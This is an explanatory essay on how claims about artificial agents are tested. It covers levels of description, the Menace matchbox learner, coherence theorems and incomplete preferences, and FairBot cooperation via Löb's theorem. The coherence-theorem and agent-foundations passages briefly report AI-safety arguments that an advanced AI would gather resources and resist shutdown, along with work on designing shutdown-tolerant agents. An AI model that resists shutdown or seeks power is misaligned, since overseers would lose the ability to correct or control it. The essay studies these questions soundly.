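# Conceptual Analysis and Implementation in the Study of Artificial Agents

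## Claims about agency and the levels at which they are made

An artificial agent is a man-made system, usually a computer program or a robot, that people describe as acting on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Examples include a chess program, a robot that sorts parcels, and a language-model agent, which engineers make by connecting a large language model to software tools and running it in a loop until it finishes a task. Theorists disagree about whether a system needs anything more to count as an agent. Some require learning, others require beliefs and desires, and a few require a kind of freedom that nothing following fixed rules could have.

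Most claims about artificial agents come from either conceptual analysis or implementation. Philosophers and theorists usually use conceptual analysis, working out what a concept such as agency requires by proposing definitions, trying them on test cases and arguing about the results. Engineers usually use implementation, writing a program, training a model or building a robot to realise a theory or a design. A theorist who has proved that every agent of some sort must behave in a certain way may see no point in building one, and an engineer may doubt that the proof applies to anything real until there is a working system. The practical question is whether anyone can test a claim about artificial agents without building one.

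Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the specific claim and on how closely the person making it is looking at the system. Some disputes about agency are probably between people who are looking at different levels of detail and have not said so.

### Levels of description

One can describe a thermostat as a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and so breaks a circuit, as a device for keeping a room at 20 degrees, or as something that wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. Evidence about the metal strip will not persuade someone whose claim was about what the thermostat wants.

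The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a process such as sight. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) lists them as the hardware, algorithmic and computational levels. For the thermostat, the computational level describes the problem, which is to keep the temperature near a set value. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, which is to compare the reading with the set value and switch the heating on if the reading is lower. The hardware level describes what carries out the procedure, such as a metal strip or a chip, and two thermostats with the same problem and procedure can have no parts in common.

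Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sorted descriptions by how they help people predict what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance finds out what the thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed. People can therefore predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if the clock is filled with liquid helium, they need the physical stance. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. On this stance, a chess computer will not take your knight because it knows that a line of play would then lose it a rook. Dennett also applies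 the intentional stance to a thermostat, which he describes as turning off the boiler once it believes that the room is warm enough.

Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively with the intentional strategy is a believer in the fullest sense, not just something that is useful to describe as one. He considers belief an objective phenomenon, but one that only someone who adopts the strategy can discern.

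Allen Newell proposed something close to this in 1982. Computer engineers already described their machines at several levels, from circuits up to the symbols that a program manipulates, and Newell added a knowledge level on top. A description at this level lists an agent's knowledge and goals, leaves out data structures and algorithms, and predicts the agent's behavior by assuming that it will use its knowledge to reach its goals (the principle of rationality). Newell took such levels to be real features of the world, whereas Dennett speaks of a strategy that an observer adopts. Dietterich's *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs* uses the knowledge level to examine which programs learn. By his definition, a program learns at that level if the description of its knowledge changes over time. Some programs that people call learners only become more efficient, so they do not learn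 at the knowledge level.

None of these schemes specifies exactly what belongs to a level. Floridi and Sanders (2004) do so in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*. They define an observable as a variable with a declared set of possible values and a statement of which feature of the system it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. For a traffic light, one might choose a single observable, colour, with the values red, amber and green. An engineer building the light would choose wavelength, a positive real number. Neither level includes the brightness of the lamp or the height of the pole. The description is completed by a behaviour, a condition that specifies which combinations of values actually occur. For example, the four lights at a crossing are never all green.

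A machine may look spontaneous because the observer has left out whatever is driving it, which matters a good deal for claims about agency. Floridi and Sanders imagine a similar case in chess, where the observer sees only which column each piece stands on. A rook that moves along its own column seems to stay where it is, and captures seem to come at random. This apparent randomness comes from leaving out the rows, since the rules of chess contain none. Adding a second view that shows only the rows restores the ordinary game.

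### One machine, three verdicts

With levels in hand, the same two philosophers define an agent by three conditions, which they set out at more length in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). Picture a system in a state $x_t$ that receives an input $i_t$ and moves to its next state by a rule $f$:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, i_t)$$

The system is interactive if it responds to a stimulus $i_t$ by changing state, autonomous if it can change state without a stimulus, and adaptable if $f$ itself can change. A system is an agent at a given level of abstraction if it meets all three conditions at that level. Floridi and Sanders deliberately left out goals, beliefs and free will because they wanted a notion of agent that would let them discuss the conduct of software without first settling whether software has a mind.

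In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) applies the definition to the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, or Menace, a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace has a matchbox for each of the 304 positions it can face on its turn, counting rotations and reflections as the same position. Each box holds coloured beads, with one colour for each legal move. A human operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and plays the matching move. After the game, the operator goes back to the boxes used, at most five. If Menace lost, the operator removes the bead that was drawn from each box. The operator replaces each of those beads with two of the same colour after a tied game, and with four after a win.

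If Menace's box for the empty board starts with four beads for each of the three distinct opening moves (corner, side, centre), the chance of opening in the centre is 4 in 12, or one third. One win from the centre raises it to 7 in 15 (about 47 per cent), one loss instead lowers it to 3 in 11 (about 27 per cent), and after enough games Menace stops losing.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on what the observer records.

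| Level | What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | The board at each turn and the result | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tournament | A long series of games and results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System | The games, the beads in every box and the operator's manual | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Somebody who watches one game has no way to see the rule of play change. Somebody who watches a tournament sees that the odds of each move in a given position drift as the games go by, and can confirm the drift with ordinary statistics, so the rule has changed and Menace is adaptable. The surprise is the last row. Write $b(s,m)$ for the number of beads for move $m$ in the box for position $s$. Menace plays $m$ with probability

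$$P(m \mid s) = \frac{b(s,m)}{\sum_{m'} b(s,m')}$$

and this formula, along with the instructions for adding and removing beads, is the same in the five-hundredth game as in the first. Only the bead counts have changed. Once the boxes are open, the bead counts are part of the machine's state, and what looked like a change of rule becomes a change of state under a fixed rule.

As with the matchboxes, if the stored numbers of any learning program count as part of its state, its rule never changes. Floridi accepts this. He holds that software that learns is an agent for the user who cannot read the code, but not for the programmer who can. Since vendors mostly hide their code from buyers, he thinks the user's level is often the appropriate one. This result is awkward for anyone who hoped that agency was a fact about the program. It also offers limited reassurance to the people who write the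 code, whose position *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) examines using the same levels. The paper considers whether an agent that rewrites its own programming could ever become so autonomous that its designer stops being responsible for what it does.

Floridi also remarks that if a system's rules are stored in its internal state, and the observer can see them there, adaptability may follow from interactivity and autonomy. That seems to conflict with his conclusion about the open matchboxes. Anyone applying the definition has to decide which part of the machine is rule and which is state, and it is not obvious that a list of observables is enough to decide this.

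Simpler devices raise a different problem. Floridi judges a thermostat observed through a video camera for 30 seconds to be interactive and adaptable but not autonomous, which leaves it one condition short of agency. When he describes a hospital thermostat by its inputs, its internal state and its control of the heater, it is only interactive. A thermostat is not an agent on either description, though Dennett was willing to credit a household one with a belief. Floridi and Sanders call a pendulum autonomous at a level that ignores gravity and air resistance, adaptive once the observer takes air resistance into account, and interactive once the observer also registers its whistling sound. If it keeps its original autonomy, the whistling pendulum meets all three conditions. They do not conclude that it is an agent, and most readers would rather give up the definition, or that choice of level,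 than accept that it is one.

### Six kinds of claim

Anyone testing a claim about agents must first say what kind of claim it is. The same sentence can be read in several ways, and strong evidence for or against one reading can be useless for another. "Agents keep their goals" might be a definition, under which a system that drops its goals does not count as a single agent over time. It might be a theorem about every possible agent, or a generalisation about most of the agents that people are likely to build. It might also be advice that a rational agent should keep its goals, because changing them would make its present goals harder to achieve.

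| Kind of claim | Example | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What agency is | An agent is an interactive, autonomous and adaptable system | Test cases, consistency, fitness for the purpose of the definition |
| That some agent is possible | A machine made of matchboxes can learn not to lose at noughts and crosses | One working case, or a proof |
| That all agents must have a property, or none can | There can be no agents in a fully determined world | A proof from stated premises, or one counterexample that both sides accept |
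| That agents tend to behave in some way | Agents with very different goals tend to gather resources | Frequencies in a stated population of agents and environments |
| That a given system is an agent | Menace, watched over a tournament, is an agent | Observation of that system at a stated level |
| How an agent ought to decide | An agent ought to choose the action with the highest expected utility | Argument from principles and from cases |

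Floridi argues that attempts to define "agent" keep failing because no level of abstraction dominates, so people revise the definition endlessly. Definitions in mathematics work because everyone has silently accepted the same level, and "whales are mammals" works because everyone defers to the zoologists' level. He proposes following Alan Turing's 1950 treatment of intelligence, which first fixed the level (a typed conversation with a hidden partner) and then stated the conditions that a machine must meet. The result is close to an operational definition, which specifies the measurement that decides whether a concept applies. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that people could demand too much exactness. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he complained of a "Socratic inquisition" into whether a concept such as belief applies in each conceivable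 state of the world. He thought such concepts have meaning only within approximate theories, so a strange borderline case does little to undermine them.

Running a program cannot directly refute a definition, but it can supply a test case that nobody had considered. For example, a philosopher who has never watched a machine learn could easily define an agent as something that changes its own rules, and not notice how hard it is to say what counts as a rule.

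Building an agent provides the strongest support for claims that some agent is possible, because one constructed case is an existence proof. Menace showed that a cardboard machine can learn to play faultless noughts and crosses by trial and error. It did not show how often such machines succeed, or whether anyone should expect to meet one. Ten failed attempts to build something are only weak evidence that it is impossible, since the builders may have chosen badly about details the theory did not specify.

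A universal claim about agency holds that all agents must have some property, or that none can. The philosopher Helen Steward, for example, argues that agency itself is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) reports that she applies this view to most animals and to even the simplest agents. If she is right, it would seem to follow that a program whose code and inputs fix its every step is not an agent, however well it plans. An engineer might offer such a program as a counterexample, but Steward can reply that it only looks like an agent. The example would then persuade no one, because the two sides never agreed on what would count as an agent. Most people who hold the view argue instead that because human beings are agents, the world is not fully determined. Universal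 claims need proof, and a proof applies to a built system only if that system satisfies the premises.

People who worry about advanced AI often claim that agents tend to behave in some way, and it is easy to offer the wrong sort of evidence for such claims. One program that hoards resources shows only that such a program is possible. To show a tendency, a researcher has to specify the population (which agents, with which goals, in which surroundings, and how much weight each gets) and then sample it or prove something about it. A single Menace that stops losing is only one case, but a hundred of them, with different starting beads and opponents, would begin to support a claim about a tendency among machines of that design, though not among agents in general.

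Claims that a given system is an agent depend on what counts as an agent as well as on facts about the system, even though they look like the most straightforwardly empirical claims about agency. Researchers have devised tests that measure aspects of agency in existing AI systems, but the verdict on Menace changed twice although the machine stayed the same. The dispute over whether language models are agents has the same form, and more data about the models will not by itself settle it.

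**How an agent ought to decide.** The best-known rule is to choose the action $a$ for which the sum

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

is largest, where $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes, $P$ gives their probabilities and $U$ says how good each one is. A program that follows the rule and loses money has not refuted it, since good decisions sometimes turn out badly. If no program could carry the rule out in any reasonable time, that would be a more serious complaint, and it is one that an attempt at implementation can bring to light. Claims of this kind also leak into claims about what a given system is. Dennett's fundamental rule for the intentional stance is to attribute to a system the beliefs and desires that it ought to have, so anyone who uses the stance to decide whether a machine is an agent has already brought in some theory of how agents ought to think.

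### Why a claim has to name its frame

Abel and his co-authors work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act by trying to collect a numerical reward. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from Xabier Barandiaran and other philosophers of biology. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions in light of that goal. Abel and his co-authors argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a commitment that the observer cannot get from observing the system. They call the four commitments together a reference frame.

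The boundary between agent and environment is the easiest to see. A person feeling the way with a stick might end at the hand or at the tip of the stick. A learning program that processes its observations through a neural network might include the random number generator and every layer of the network, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a result of Nan Jiang's that the choice of boundary can change both the agent's best policy (a rule from situations to actions) and the standard measure of error in its value estimates.

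They illustrate the source of action with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down. In a sense, falling is something the wall does, but the push came from elsewhere, whereas a bird that flaps its wings seems to be the origin of its own movement. Zachary Kenton and co-workers turned this intuition into a method for finding agents in a causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which. They noted that whether the method finds an agent depends on which variables the modeller chose to include.

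Goals raise the hardest problem. Every system with an output behaves as if it had some goal or other: a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Reinforcement learning has an exact version of the point. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward that it can expect, with later rewards counting for less by a factor $\gamma$:

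$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Observed behaviour alone never determines a system's goal. If every reward $r_t$ is zero, then $V^{\pi} = 0$ for every policy, so anything a system does is optimal for that empty goal. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour therefore add a principle to rule out empty goals, such as a preference for simple goals or Dennett's test of whether it is useful to describe the system as having a goal at all.

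Adaptation raises the same problem as the matchboxes. A fixed policy can be said to adapt, because its output changes when its input changes, or never to adapt, because it always gives the same output for the same input. Abel and colleagues use a theorem from their earlier work to say that every policy can be classified either way, depending on which changes in behaviour the observer regards as meaningful.

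Suppose someone says only that a certain thermostat is an agent. Two testers draw the boundary around the whole device and accept "keep the room at 20 degrees" as its goal because it predicts the device's behavior well. The first counts any response to a change in temperature as adaptation and reports that the thermostat is an agent. The second counts only a change in the switching rule as adaptation and reports that it is not. They have the same readings, and neither has made a mistake. No further reading could show which of them tested the original claim, because the claim was compatible with both results. The same problem affects claims about what all or most agents do, since the tester has to know which systems to count.

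One may well object that this makes agency a matter of choice. If the commitments are "arbitrary", as Abel and colleagues call them, then a company that does not want its product to be an agent can pick a frame in which it is not one, and anyone can pick a frame in which a rock is an agent.

The objection is partly confused, because once someone has fixed the frame, the answer is no longer a matter of choice. At the tournament level, for example, whether the rule of play has drifted is a statistical question. The speed of a train is also relative to a frame, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. However, the comparison with physics makes the idea look stronger than it is. Physicists have exact rules for translating between frames, and some quantities are the same in all of them. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. They describe their case as purely philosophical and leave both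 the mathematical definition of a frame and the proof of their main claim to future work.

Floridi and Sanders allow several levels of abstraction in one analysis only if the analyst writes down how their observables correspond, and they require that what holds at the more detailed level be consistent with what holds at the coarser one. Menace would fit this scheme, because anyone who has the bead counts can calculate the changing odds that a spectator at the tournament sees. The two verdicts therefore describe the same machine without contradiction.

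The choice of frame is also less free than "arbitrary" suggests, because some frames have no predictive value. Dennett imagines a strategy that predicts people's behaviour from their dates of birth. Anyone may adopt it, but if it worked for some people, that would be a discovery that they were astrological systems. So far as anyone knows, there are none. Treating a rock as wanting to convince onlookers that it is a rock fails in much the same way. Predictive success is a rather permissive test, though. Dennett accepts descriptions of apple trees as cautious about concluding that spring has come, and even of lightning as something that can be tricked into taking a second-best path to the ground, as an electrician told him.

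The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that talk of goals is worth having where it unifies behaviour that mechanical explanations can't. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different cues. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but the description "it wants food and does what it thinks will get it" does. A thermostat seems not to meet this criterion, since one switch accounts for everything it does.

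Abel and colleagues concede that they do not know which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Their argument shows that more than one frame is plausible for most systems, but not that all frames are equally good. A researcher can test a claim without settling the general question by stating the frame before collecting data, giving the purpose that recommends it, and then repeating the analysis in the other frames that a reasonable critic might prefer. If the verdict holds in all of them, the choice of frame is much less of a concern for that system. If the verdict changes, as it does for Menace when somebody opens the boxes, the remaining disagreement is about which frame suits the purpose, and more games of noughts and crosses will not resolve it.

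## What argument and proof can settle

Theorists can often settle a claim about all possible agents by finding a proof or a counterexample. They have done so for the claims that any capable agent must maximise expected utility and that self-interested players who meet once will always betray each other.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C, then swaps C for B, B for A, and A for C, paying 1 each time. It now has what it started with and is 3 poorer. If the offers continue, it will be 30 poorer after ten rounds. Economists and philosophers call this a money pump.

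The loss follows from the preferences and the offers, so nobody has to build the agent to see that it will happen. This assumes that the agent judges each offer by itself, that its preferences stay fixed, and that somebody offers the trades. A person with circular preferences among holidays, for example, may never meet such a trader.

People often use the money pump to support a much larger conclusion, which also draws on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it for preferences between lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The theorem has four conditions:

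- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: there are no cycles like the one above.
- Continuity: small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.

If an agent's preferences meet all four, there is a function $u$ from outcomes to numbers such that the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as lottery $M$ exactly when

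$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\geq\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

Such an agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything. Since an agent with circular preferences ends up poorer, Levine suggests that competition may select for agents that look like maximisers.

Many writers on AI safety have put this more strongly. They appealed to "coherence theorems", according to which an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would avoid such strategies and so would maximise expected utility, and that it would then probably gather resources and resist being shut down.

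Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems cited for the claim that agents that do not maximize expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and found that none of them supports it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies, and neither does Savage's theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

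Completeness is a real constraint on an agent's preferences, even though an agent that has to choose will always choose something. There are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Thornley contrasts this with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where someone with no preference may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent it. The album would need the same utility as the egg both with and without the dollar, which would make the dollar worth nothing.

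A gap may expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose the agent prefers A to A⁻, which is A minus 1, but has a gap between B and each of them. It may swap A for B, because it does not prefer A to B, and then swap B for A⁻, because it does not prefer B to A⁻. It has then lost 1 and gained nothing. However, its preferences did not force it to make either swap, and Thornley proposes a policy that prevents the loss. Under this policy, the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down, so after giving up A it refuses A⁻ and keeps B.

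The policy never requires this agent to act against a preference. It would work less well for the agent with circular preferences. Once that agent has traded C for B, the policy forbids it to take A, because it has turned down C and likes A less than C. But it prefers A to B, so it can stop the pump only by acting against that preference.

Thornley's proof that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences assumes that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can work backwards from what it would do later. The agent also has to remember what it has turned down, so a program given only its current holdings cannot follow the policy.

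One commenter replied that coherence theorems do exist, and proved one under the post. The theorem concerns a set of possible worlds and a function that gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any world to any other. If nobody can make money by leading the agent round a loop of worlds, then an agent that would pay to go from $w_1$ to $w_2$, and from $w_2$ to $w_3$, must demand payment to go from $w_3$ back to $w_1$. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The commenter had already noted that the theorem assumes completeness, since the function has a value for every pair of worlds. By the end of the exchange they more or less agreed that avoiding dominated strategies does not by itself make an agent an expected-utility maximiser, and that people had left out the assumption of completeness. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had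 made a serious error or had only simplified, as people do when they put a theorem into English.

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) raised a more interesting difficulty. Wentworth had argued four years earlier that incomplete preferences could be harmless, but had since changed his mind. He and Lorell compare an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members each have a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If they start with mushroom and are offered only those two trades, they keep it, although both prefer pepperoni.

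John and David could do better by signing a contract before the offers arrive, under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they set the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before, the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. When both vetoes lapse, the pair have a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to commit itself to complete ones.

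In a comment under *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley replied that the argument considers only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, which is to turn down any trade that some committee member dislikes, without considering later trades. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops a rule that does look ahead. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now, and picks any of them that was not already worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that this agent avoids both the losses that its preferences would force on it and those they would merely allow, even when it is uncertain what will happen. He also argues that an agent that knows what choices it might face will not come to act as if it had no gaps in its preferences, however many choices it makes. For some cases where the agent lacks this knowledge, he proves that certain gaps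 always remain. This matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use such gaps to design agents that do not resist shutdown.

A description of one counterexample was therefore enough to refute the claim that every agent that avoids sure losses maximises expected utility. The counterexample does not settle whether the agents that companies train will mostly resemble maximisers. Wentworth and Lorell mention that designers or a training process might complete an agent's preferences before it makes any trades, and they could be right. That depends on how people select and train agents, which we cannot learn from a theorem about preferences.

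### Programs that read each other's code

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing what the other does. In one version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 2.

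The situation changes if the players are programs and each receives the other's source code before it chooses. Theorists had realised by the 1980s that a program could then cooperate safely with exact copies of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. It never gets 0, but it is brittle, since it defects against a copy in which somebody has renamed one variable. A program could instead run its opponent's code to predict its move. But if the opponent does the same, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

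Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that takes the source code of an opponent X and searches for a proof that X cooperates with FairBot. The proof must be in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because one can encode programs as numbers. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise. As long as everything provable in PA is true, FairBot never gets 0, because it cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it.

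It is much less obvious what happens when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so both cooperating and both defecting look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev proved in an unpublished draft that they cooperate.

His proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\text{PA} \vdash \varphi$ to mean that there is a proof of the sentence $\varphi$ in PA, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses the same fact inside PA. Löb's theorem is:

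$$\text{If } \text{PA} \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } \text{PA} \vdash \varphi$$

By Löb's theorem, PA proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ only for sentences $\varphi$ that it already proves. This may be surprising, since the formula just means that if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true. Levine notes that when $\varphi$ is a contradiction, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

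The theorem is easier to believe once one has seen why it holds. Gödel found a way to write sentences that refer to themselves, so there is a sentence $L$ that is equivalent in PA to "if $L$ is provable, then $\varphi$":

$$L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to \varphi)$$

Suppose $L$ has a proof. Then $\Box L \to \varphi$ has a proof, and so does $\Box L$, because one can check any actual proof within PA. Together these give a proof of $\varphi$. This reasoning also works inside PA, so $\text{PA} \vdash \Box L \to \Box\varphi$. The theorem's hypothesis is that $\text{PA} \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$, so $\text{PA} \vdash \Box L \to \varphi$. This last formula is just $L$, so we have proved $L$, and therefore $\Box L$ and $\varphi$.

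Now take two FairBots, which may come from different programmers. Let $A$ be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let $B$ be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. By the definition of the programs, $\text{PA} \vdash \Box A \to B$ and $\text{PA} \vdash \Box B \to A$. If there is a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, FairBot 2 finds it and cooperates too, and the same holds the other way round.
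2. Combining these gives $\text{PA} \vdash (\Box A \wedge \Box B) \to (A \wedge B)$.
3. Anyone with a proof of "$A$ and $B$" can extract a proof of each, so $\text{PA} \vdash \Box(A \wedge B) \to (\Box A \wedge \Box B)$.
4. From steps 2 and 3, $\text{PA} \vdash \Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, $\text{PA} \vdash A \wedge B$, so both programs cooperate.

Step 4 shows only that both programs cooperate if there is a proof that they do. Löb's theorem lets us drop that condition and conclude that they cooperate. The outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, even though such a program sounds more generous than FairBot. The proof uses the same five steps, with defection in place of cooperation.

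For programs in general, there is no reliable method for working out who will cooperate, because some programs run for ever and no procedure can identify all of them. Barasz and colleagues get round this by restricting themselves to modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on whether certain statements about its opponent's moves are provable. FairBot is one, since for any opponent $X$:

$$[\text{FairBot}(X) = C] \leftrightarrow \Box[X(\text{FairBot}) = C]$$

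where $C$ stands for cooperating. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because its move depends on how somebody has written the opponent's code, even if that makes no difference to what the opponent does.

When two modal agents meet, their formulas refer to each other like a pair of simultaneous equations. Because every mention of a move comes inside a $\Box$, a theorem of provability logic guarantees exactly one solution. One can find it by evaluating the formulas level by level, starting from level 0. At each level, $\Box\varphi$ counts as true if $\varphi$ is true at all lower levels, so every $\Box\varphi$ is true at level 0, which has no levels below it. Eventually each formula's truth value stops changing, and that final value gives the agent's actual move.

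When FairBot plays DefectBot, "DefectBot cooperates" is false at every level because DefectBot always defects. At level 0, "it is provable that DefectBot cooperates" still counts as true, so FairBot's entry is C. At level 1, there is a lower level at which DefectBot defects, so FairBot's entry is D there and at every higher level.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above | Move |
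|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | Cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | Defects |
| FairBot against CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | Defects |

CooperateBot always cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it and gets 2, when defecting would have got it 3. PrudentBot corrects this. It cooperates if there is both a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it and a proof, in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program to check such results, but with patience the table can be checked by hand.

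PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which some readers will find nasty. Barasz and colleagues answer that a person with a cold can be described as being in a prisoner's dilemma with the virus, which plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. They also give a one-line proof that no program does best against every opponent. For any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others.

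FairBot as defined searches through infinitely many proofs, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) considers a version that examines only proofs up to some length $k$. It proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two of these programs cooperate if $k$ is large enough, rather than each searching up to the limit, finding nothing and defecting. According to Levine, nobody has yet calculated a large enough $k$ for a specific proof system. Levine also reports that Duclaux and co-workers have checked cooperation proofs of this type in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. That makes an error in the logic very unlikely, but it doesn't show whether any two real programs will ever be in this situation.

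Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in one-off prisoner's dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". Real agents do not exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the proof searches could take impossibly long. The theorems do show that robust cooperation between programs is possible.

### Whether a theory of agents needs experiments

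Work like this belongs to agent foundations, a field that seeks general, mostly mathematical theories of agents, usually for the sake of AI safety. People in the field often hear that they should run experiments. One of them, Alex Altair (2025), replied in *Agent foundations* that he could hardly think how an experiment would be relevant to his work, and that running one would make as much sense as soldering a prototype.

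Altair gives several reasons. Agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, so he sees no need to consult any particular material. He also thinks researchers already have the facts they need. A chemist could never have found out by thinking alone which of many possible laws matter obeys, but people already know the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms behind AI. They do not yet understand what follows from them, such as what fraction of AI systems will show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as money or power. Altair believes that what he already knows settles his research questions, much as axioms settle whether a conjecture is true. He sees little use in studying current models, which in his view do not show the phenomenon he wants to explain. The powerful agents that would show it do not exist yet,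 and he thinks building one just to learn from it would be far too dangerous.

Altair's main precedent is computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot calculate in principle. Alan Turing published his version of it in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and theorists have since worked out much of the theory of quantum computing ahead of the machines. Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's day could have discovered computability theory without knowing anything about transistors, but he doubts that Archimedes could have, because nothing in Archimedes' life would have led him to think of a computing machine.

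In the longest reply to the post, an anonymous critic thought that Altair had missed what experiments are for. A proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the mathematics describes anything real. For every mathematical model that captures a complicated system, a great many similar-looking ones do not. The critic added that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did.

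The critic also argued that researchers do have something to experiment on. Human beings are generally intelligent and behave like agents some of the time, and current AI models are cheap to run and at least somewhat agentic. If a theory of agency can't be applied to either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first really powerful AI. Computability may be a lucky exception, because computation turned out to have a simple and exact definition, while people have had less success formalising plenty of other intuitive ideas. Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, suggested that agents might turn out to be more like the complex systems studied in biology, where scientists can prove some things but have to simulate or observe the rest.

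This criticism of the precedent seems right to me as far as it goes, but the history is more complicated than either side allows.

Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair replied that he was not very confident of his version. In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person, and Turing began his analysis with what a person can do with pencil and paper. This supports Altair's position because Turing needed no laboratory, but it also supports the critic's because he was describing something anyone could observe.

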